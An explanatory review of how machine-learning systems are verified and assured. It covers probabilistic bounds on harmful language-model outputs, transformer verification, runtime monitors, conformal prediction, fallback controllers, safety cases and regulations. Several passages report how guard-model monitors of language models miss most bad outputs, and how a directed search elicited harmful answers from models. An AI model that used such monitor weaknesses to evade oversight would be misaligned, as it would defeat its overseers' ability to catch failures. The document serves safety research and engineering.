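In one experiment, researchers asked a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for the ingredients of an explosive and gave each method a budget of about 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful response, which showed only that the rate was below about 5%. The directed search proved that the rate was at least 0.00004%, or about one in 2.4 million. These bounds differ by a factor of about 120,000. The check flagged any response that mentioned one of three chemical names, so it could also flag harmless text.

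Such a bound can prove that a model is unsafe by some standard, but never that it is safe, because the search may have missed other harmful responses. The search also produces examples of harmful responses. With Microsoft's Phi-4, it found an unlikely first token that regularly led to harmful answers, which the developers could use in further training. Wadhwa and colleagues built a faster version of the method and report that, with the same budget, it certified no prompts as safe and fewer as risky than BEAVER did.

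### Bounding transformers directly

Other researchers are extending exact and near-exact verifiers to transformers. The main obstacle is attention, the step in which a transformer decides how much each token should influence another. It gives every token a score s and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K))

Raising one score lowers the weights of all the other tokens, so a verifier can't bound each weight separately without losing precision.

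Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) solve part of this problem exactly in *Vertex-Softmax*. Given a range for each token's score, a verifier must find the lowest possible average of the tokens' values, weighted according to those scores. They proved that this minimum always occurs with each score at the top or bottom of its range, and with the high scores on the tokens with the smallest values. For K tokens, the verifier therefore has to check only K + 1 combinations instead of 2^K.

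For three tokens with values of 1, 2 and 3, where each e^s lies between 1 and 2, the four candidates give averages of 2, 1.75, 1.8 and 2. The minimum is 1.75, which occurs when only the token with value 1 has a high score.

With 16 tokens per image and changes of up to about eight shades per pixel, the method let the verifier certify 78% of the images that small networks correctly classified as handwritten zeros or ones, up from 20%. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. In tests on artificial attention layers, the certified share fell from 18% with four tokens to zero with 32 or more. Token count isn't the only factor, since a network with 49 tokens did well on zeros and ones. But language models handle thousands of tokens in dozens of layers, and the bounds get looser with each layer.

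Another approach is to replace the transformer with something easier to analyse. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) converts a one-layer transformer into an approximate weighted automaton, a machine with a limited number of states for which verification methods already exist. They note that a verifier that can only run the model can't feasibly prove a claim about every text up to even a modest length, because the number of texts grows exponentially with length.

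Their conversion has a similar problem because it fills a table with the model's output for every pair of text fragments up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and fragments of up to two tokens, the table would have about 10¹⁸ entries, so the method is still far from practical for a real language model.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes guarantees about what happens when someone acts on a model's text or labels. A proof about those outputs alone doesn't cover the consequences. A system would need a world model, which describes how its actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For example, the verifier might prove that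 the probability of a collision is below one in a million per trip.

The competition benchmarks that include equations for a moving machine already have these parts on a very small scale. Proponents want to extend the idea to much more capable systems. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed the idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed.

The best argument in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is that the world model needs to include only the effects that matter to the specification. Where possible, it should err on the side of caution. A car's world model, for example, could assume a top speed for a pedestrian instead of predicting where the pedestrian will walk. The verifier could also check each plan before the car carries it out, instead of analysing the network that produced it. The size of the network would then make no difference.

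Suppose the world model assumes only that pedestrians move no faster than 3 metres per second. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that reacts within half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared takes about 2.6 seconds and 24 metres to stop. In that time a pedestrian can cover about 8 metres. If the car always slows early enough to stop before anyone could reach its path, it will never drive into a pedestrian, however strangely people behave.

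On a city street, though, nearly everyone on the pavement is within 8 metres of the car's path, so the car could hardly ever drive at that speed. The developer could make the car useful by assuming that people on the pavement stay there, but that assumption is false whenever a child runs into the road. The proof also takes pedestrians' positions as given. If the car's detector misses a wheelchair user, the proof is still valid for a world model that omits her, but it doesn't guarantee her safety.

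### Are the world model and specification available?

Critics think these problems are unavoidable in open settings such as city streets. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) wrote *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* before the proposal appeared, but their objections apply to it. They point out that people use machine learning precisely where surroundings are open and changing, and where the specifications that very reliable conventional software depends on are usually missing. They also doubt that verification methods that already struggle with a few thousand lines of ordinary code will work for networks with billions of neurons.

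Andrew Dickson argues against such proposals in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He says that a proof is about a description of the world, and that nobody has rules or measurements detailed enough to support a strong guarantee about something as complicated as a human body.

One answer is to learn the world model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that improve a predictive model as they act, while building a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. In early work it cites, researchers learned world models whose simplified versions have measurable error, and used learned models to improve an agent's behaviour with a safety guarantee. These results support parts of the plan, but the combined system was still a goal for the next generation of agents.

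A learned world model is trained on incomplete data and may be as opaque as the system it is supposed to check, so it brings back the problems it was meant to solve. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions don't establish safety, because errors at any stage from observation to control can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. Even rare errors become likely over time. If a world model has a 99.9% chance of predicting each tenth of a second correctly, and its errors are independent, it has a 55% chance of getting through a minute without an error.

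On present evidence, the critics are right about open settings. Nobody has a specification of harm that covers a general-purpose assistant, and BEAVER's short word-level checks fall far short of one. The proponents have a stronger case where physical quantities describe everything that matters, such as in keeping aircraft a certain distance apart. A cautious world model is possible there, and engineers can test its assumptions separately.

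For other systems, Bensalem and colleagues recommend statistical guarantees. Developers would first use testing and verification to find and fix faults in the learned component until they stop making progress. They would then bound its failure rate and work out what that implies for the whole system. This is easier to achieve than a proof about the world, but the bound would have the usual limits of statistical testing.

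## How are systems built and approved around a model that cannot be fully checked?

Engineers can use a model they can't fully check, as long as the rest of the system limits the harm from its errors. For example, a monitor can reject doubtful inputs, and a simpler controller can take over when the model seems to be failing. The developers then have to convince a regulator or customer that the whole system is safe enough, usually with a written argument and test evidence.

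### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A run-time monitor watches a model in use and signals when the system should not rely on the model's output. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. An operating-domain monitor checks whether the stated conditions of use, such as daylight, are met. An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data. A model-scope monitor is meant to predict whether the model will get a particular input wrong, even if that input resembles the training data.

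Road signs show why a car might need all three. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that a Chinese sign lies outside the operating domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the training data may include too few examples of it. A network may also fail to learn a sign because of how its developers trained it, and an out-of-distribution monitor could then fail to flag the image as unusual.

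SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to about 3% of its size and then rebuilds it. Because it was trained on SMIRK's images, it rebuilds similar ones well and others badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the copy exceeds 0.004, the monitor rejects the image. Borg and colleagues first gave it the whole camera image. This worked for nightfall and heavy fog but not for cones and other small objects, which changed too few pixels. They now give it only the area around the detected object. Within 10 metres it still couldn't reliably distinguish cylinders from people, so they switched it off at that range.

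On the development team's test images, the monitor removed most false detections but also made the system miss a few pedestrians. It made the system miss pedestrians much more often on the images that independent engineers used for the final check. There, it cut false detections within 80 metres from 0.21 to 0.015 per hundred images but raised the share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%.

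That is still below the limit of 7%, but 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses at all distances were images of one figure, a construction worker. The three figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so the monitor probably treated his work clothes as a sign of an unfamiliar object. SMIRK keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so a single false alarm could stop the car from braking for him at all. The car braked for him in all four of the main simulated drives that included him. But the monitor wrongly rejected only about 4% of his images, and a problem that rare could easily not appear in four drives.

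### How often monitors are wrong

Researchers often compare monitors by setting each one to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and measuring the percentage of familiar inputs it also rejects. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that a perfect monitor scores 0% on this measure and a useless one about 95%. Some researchers instead set each monitor to accept 95% of familiar inputs and measure the percentage of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts, but the scores for perfect and useless monitors do not change.

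How well a monitor detects unfamiliar input depends heavily on the kind of input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) introduces a monitor for a classifier trained on 200 ImageNet categories. On one collection of unfamiliar photographs it scored 1.55%, where lower is better, and the next-best method scored 27.20%. On pictures of textures it scored 35.48%, and another method did better with 20.19%. A developer who doesn't know what will appear on the road can't tell which of these figures to expect. If a monitor rejected even 1.55% of familiar images, a camera taking ten images a second would trigger a false alarm about every six seconds.

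Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs measure other things. Some measure the model's uncertainty, and others measure an input's distance from the training examples in the network's activations. A network may be unsure about a person half hidden by a post in an ordinary scene, and very sure that a lamp post is a pedestrian. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data don't correct this mismatch.

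A monitor that reads a network's activations also depends on what the network has learned to represent. The National Academies committee calls networks "lazy" because they learn only the features that their training task requires. If a detector's training did not require it to represent wheels, the monitor may find no sign of a wheelchair in the detector's activations. The committee adds that developers can test a monitor only on novelties they have thought of, and that nobody can check before use whether these resemble the ones the system will encounter.

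Another approach is to predict the detector's errors directly. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor on images in which a detector had or hadn't missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's activations with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model, and treats disagreement as a warning. The table shows the share of people the detector found in the images each monitor accepted, with every monitor set to a 5% false-alarm rate.

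| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow and fog | Average of six unfamiliar styles and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (a standard method) | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in ordinary photographs, so the standard method hardly helped. The new monitor helped a great deal on ordinary photographs, but it helped only slightly more than the standard method under unfamiliar conditions, which are the main reason to have a monitor. These figures also leave out people in the rejected images, whose safety depends on what the system does after an alarm.

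Monitors for language models miss a lot too. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that a guard model, which reads another model's outputs and flags behaviour the developers would not want, caught an average of 38.8% of bad outputs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Adding two detectors of unfamiliar text raised this to 44.8%. If one output in 10,000 were bad, a million outputs would include 100 bad ones. The combined monitor would catch about 45 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so people would have to review more than 200 alerts for each bad output caught.

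### Conformal prediction

Developers can also show a model's uncertainty by having it give several answers. Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of labels that contains the true one at a rate the developer chooses. For example, the National Academies committee shows three photographs of a fox squirrel, each with a 99% prediction set that includes "fox squirrel."

Suppose a developer wants the set to be right 80% of the time and has nine labelled road images that the classifier was not trained on.

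1. For each image, the developer subtracts the probability that the classifier gave the correct label from 1. The result is a score that is high when the classifier did badly. In order, the nine scores are 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
2. The developer takes the eighth-smallest score, 0.70, as the threshold. With n images and a target rate r, the rule is to take the score in position (n + 1) × r, rounded up, which here is 10 × 0.8 = 8.
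3. For a new image, the system outputs every label with a score of 0.70 or less, which means a probability of at least 30%.

If the classifier gives a new image probabilities of 50% for "pedestrian", 35% for "cyclist" and 15% for "cone", the set is "pedestrian or cyclist". A car should brake for either, so it doesn't need to distinguish between them.

The method works because the score of the new image's true label is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are put in order. In eight of those places the score is no higher than 0.70, so the set contains the true label. This reasoning does not depend on how the classifier works, so the method suits large, opaque models.

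The argument holds only if the new image comes from the same data distribution as the nine. Suppose fog degrades the classifier so that the true label scores above 0.70 in 45% of images. The prediction sets would then include the true label only 55% of the time, and nothing in the output would show the change. The National Academies committee therefore wants developers to calibrate models for the data the models receive in use. A car can sometimes calibrate its model on the road, because within seconds it can observe where a pedestrian went and compare that with its prediction.

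The promised rate is also an average, so the sets could leave out the right label for every wheelchair user and still meet it. Very high rates also require a lot of data. To promise 99.9999%, a developer needs at least 999,999 labelled images. With fewer, the rule selects a position beyond the end of the list, and the only safe set contains every possible label, which gives the car no information.

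### Handing over to a simpler controller

A warning is useful only if the system can respond to it safely. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), pairs a learned controller with a simpler one that engineers can verify. The learned controller normally runs the system. Many times a second, a small program checks whether the simple controller could still bring the system to a safe state, and it gives that controller control before this becomes impossible.

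For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the safe state might be a standstill. With speed v, a brake delay t and deceleration b, the car needs this distance to stop:

d = v·t + v²/(2b)

A car travelling at 15 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, needs 3 + 16.1 = 19.1 metres to stop. If the program checks ten times a second, the car travels another 1.5 metres between checks, so the simple controller must take over at about 20.6 metres. As long as the handover works, nobody has to prove that the learned controller would have braked.

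The guarantee holds only if the physical assumptions are correct. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the car needs 35.1 metres to stop. A program written for a dry road would hand over control about 15 metres too late.

The safe state also has to be safe in the situation where it is used. The driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a woman along the road while pulling over, which is usually a sensible response. Many Waymos blocked junctions when they stopped during a power cut, although stopping is reasonable for one car that can't interpret its surroundings. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its backup must be able to keep it flying until it can land.

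Reaching a safe state takes time, which limits how long the machine-learning model can take to decide. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) considers a neural network that detects "No Entry" signs as an aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn a distracted pilot. At the maximum taxiing speed of 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft travels 46 metures during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 while braking. The camera has to detect the sign from up to 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds. In that time the network processes 12 images, and the system uses the 12 results to decide whether there is a sign.

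A backup also needs its own way of sensing the danger. SMIRK's radar doesn't depend on the network, but the car brakes only if the network also recognises a pedestrian. Braking for every radar object would prevent some misses but also make the car brake for cones. Borg and colleagues considered needless braking potentially fatal and judged that the driver could not counteract it. SMIRK's fallback is therefore the driver, who can still brake if the network misses a pedestrian.

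People often serve as the fallback for language models too, by approving a proposed action before the system carries it out. *Machine Learning in the Wild* (Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 open-source projects, in fields such as healthcare and driving, in which a model's output leads to a decision or recommendation. Of these, 36 had no human step in their code. Confidence thresholds, among the simplest safeguards, appeared only seven times. One driving project sent a model's commands directly to the throttle and brakes. The study shows what developers build, which isn't necessarily in use on roads or in hospitals.

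### Why similar models fail together

Engineers traditionally protect a system against a broken part by adding a spare. This works when parts wear out at different times. Running two copies of a trained neural network doesn't protect against its errors, because both copies give the same wrong answer to the same image.

Training the second network separately helps only where its errors differ from the first's. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000. But if half of each detector's misses are people absent from both training sets, such as wheelchair users, and both detectors always miss them, the pair misses about one pedestrian in 200, which is 50 times as many.

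*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* provides some evidence that combining monitors for language models helps more when they use different methods. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an ensemble of guard models caught 37.0% of bad outputs, slightly fewer than the 38.8% that a single guard model caught. Adding detectors of unfamiliar text, which use a different method, did help. Engineers can apply the same idea in a car by combining a camera with radar, since glare that blinds the camera doesn't affect the radar.

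Safety also depends on how the system combines its components' outputs. SMIRK brakes only if the radar, the network, the monitor and a final set of simple rules all agree. Each additional check can prevent needless braking, but it can also stop the car from braking for a real person, as the monitor did with the construction worker. A system that brakes when any one sensor reports a person is less likely to miss someone but more likely to brake needlessly. Unless a new component provides better information, adding it can reduce one hazard only by increasing the other.

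### A safety case for the pedestrian detector

Developers can combine all this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, applies the idea to learned components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages and provides a standard argument pattern for each. SMIRK's developers used AMLAS for their pedestrian detector and produced the 34 documents and other items of evidence that it requires.

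| Stage | What SMIRK's developers had to show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | How the detector could contribute to an accident | Hazard workshop |
| Requirements | That the limits on the detector's errors would control those hazards | Formal inspection by engineers from the partner organisations |
| Data | That the images were relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Automated checks and a second inspection |
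| Learning | That the trained network met the limits | 139,526 test images |
| Verification | That it also met them in independent tests | 208,884 images of figures and objects not used in development |
| Deployment | That the whole car braked when it should | 38 simulated scenarios, each repeated with small random changes |

Borg and colleagues started their safety argument from two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else. The car must therefore brake if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian. From this requirement they derived two more for the detector. It must identify a pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and it must reject objects unlike its training data. Numerical limits, such as missing no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, make these requirements testable.

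The requirements then determine the data. The developers' scripts moved eight human figures through 616 scenarios each, with different speeds, directions and distances. Half the figures were men and 37.5% were women, compared with 57% and 31% of pedestrians killed in Sweden. The developers raised the share of women to reduce the risk of bias. But the only child was a boy and the only road worker was a man, because the simulator offered no others. The requirements also cover only upright people, which would seem to exclude wheelchair users. A safety case puts such gaps in writing, where a reviewer can object to them, but it doesn't fill them.

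Test results support the claims about the network and the car. In all 25 pedestrian scenarios, the car began braking as soon as the radar predicted a collision within four seconds. It never braked for a cone or other object. It still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios because there was too little time to stop. In one of them, the person started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second.

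Every safety case also rests on assumptions. Hawkins and colleagues limit AMLAS to the learned component and take the safety requirements for the whole system as given. The pattern includes this as an explicit assumption, which developers must justify in a separate safety case for the whole system. Hodge and colleagues add that developers must maintain the argument throughout the system's life, because changes in its surroundings can invalidate the original evidence.

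### What authorities ask about data and verification

Regulators and standards bodies ask for much of the same evidence, but their documents have different legal force.

| Document | Data | Verification | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance for aviation | Complete and representative of the operating domain, with separate sets for training and testing | Evidence that the model works on new inputs, and monitoring in use | Second edition in March 2024, formal proposal in November 2025 |
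| ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles | Safety requirements for datasets, from design to maintenance | Tests and safety analysis, collected in an assurance argument | Published in December 2024 |
| FDA guidance on planned updates to medical devices | Methods for collecting and managing new data | Tests and pass marks for each planned change | Final guidance in December 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Law since August 2024, with later starting dates for these duties |

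None of these documents sets a general error rate for learned models, so developers have to derive one for each use, which is often the hardest step. Aviation, for example, has clear safety targets for whole systems, but Pai finds that the available guidance doesn't explain how to turn a target into a requirement for a network. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, began with Level 1 systems, which assist a human, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). The 2024 edition of EASA's guidance added systems that work more closely with people.

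Pai shows how to do so for the "No Entry" signs. A lost warning counts as a minor failure because the pilot should also see the sign, so the allowed rate is one in 1,000 flight hours. An analysis of the system's parts allows four missed signs in 10,000 flights. An aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight, so he halves this to two misses per 10,000 signs. Suppose the system needs to detect the sign in at least six of the 12 images. If errors in successive images were independent, a network that missed the sign in 12% of images would meet the target, with about 1.6 failures per 10,000 signs. But if glare hid one sign in 1,000 from the camera in all 12 images, the system would fail at least ten times per 10,000 signs. A requirement for single images is therefore not enough without evidence about how errors cluster.

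EASA also requires a description of the operating domain, including limits on weather, location and time of day. This description is difficult to write when nobody can fully specify the operating conditions.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends two existing standards for cars to learned components. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448 deals with harm that occurs even though everything works as designed, for example because a camera can't see through fog. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before experts agree on a full international standard, and it is not legally binding by itself.

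Because retraining produces a new model, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what could go wrong. For example, the maker of a pneumonia detector might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner and release the new version only if it did no worse at any hospital already using the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Other significant changes still need a new application.

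The EU AI Act has the broadest scope. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires developers to record where data came from, look for gaps and biases, and consider where and in what setting the system will be used. The data must be error-free only "to the best extent possible", which is realistic because many labels are wrong even in well-known test sets. Article 15 requires developers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. It also requires suitable measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples, though a developer can take these measures without being able to show that the data have not been poisoned.

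These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. The Act as adopted in 2024 leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own safety laws, so Articles 10 and 15 wouldn't apply directly to a detector like SMIRK's. They do cover AI in many medical devices.

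### Can a safety case become paperwork?

Critics say that evidence of this kind can look thorough without making anyone safer. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that benchmark scores describe a component, whereas safety depends on how the component interacts with people, organisations and other equipment. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. SMIRK's two simulated collisions are a small example, because the detector responded without delay in both.

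Kroll and colleagues also warn that organisations may carry out risk management for its own sake. In their example, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways, Boeing didn't tell pilots about the differences, and fatal crashes followed.

SMIRK's safety case contains a less serious problem of this kind. Its requirements allow the detector to miss a pedestrian in two or more of five successive images in at most 1% of sequences, but the table of results uses a limit of 3%. In the independent tests with the monitor switched on, the figure was 2.3%, which is within the table's limit but above the required one. This may be only a clerical error, but Borg and colleagues concluded that the detector met all its requirements.

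Supporters of safety cases can reply that a reader can find this error only because the developers wrote down the requirement, the result and the link between them. A benchmark score alone would not have revealed it. AMLAS also addresses part of the objection about scores, because it requires developers to start from a hazard and explain how each measurement relates to it. This defence of safety cases is convincing when independent reviewers can see the evidence and refuse approval, but much weaker when a company writes and judges its own case.

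Safety cases are even harder to write for general-purpose models. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases assume precise specifications and stable designs, whereas developers discover many of a large model's abilities only after training it. Developers often also lack an agreed correct answer to test against, so they argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Lee and colleagues offer templates for such arguments and propose linking each claim to live measurements, so that a change in the model prompts a review of the case. Keeping the case current is harder for a company that builds its product on another company's model, because the supplier may update the model without notice.
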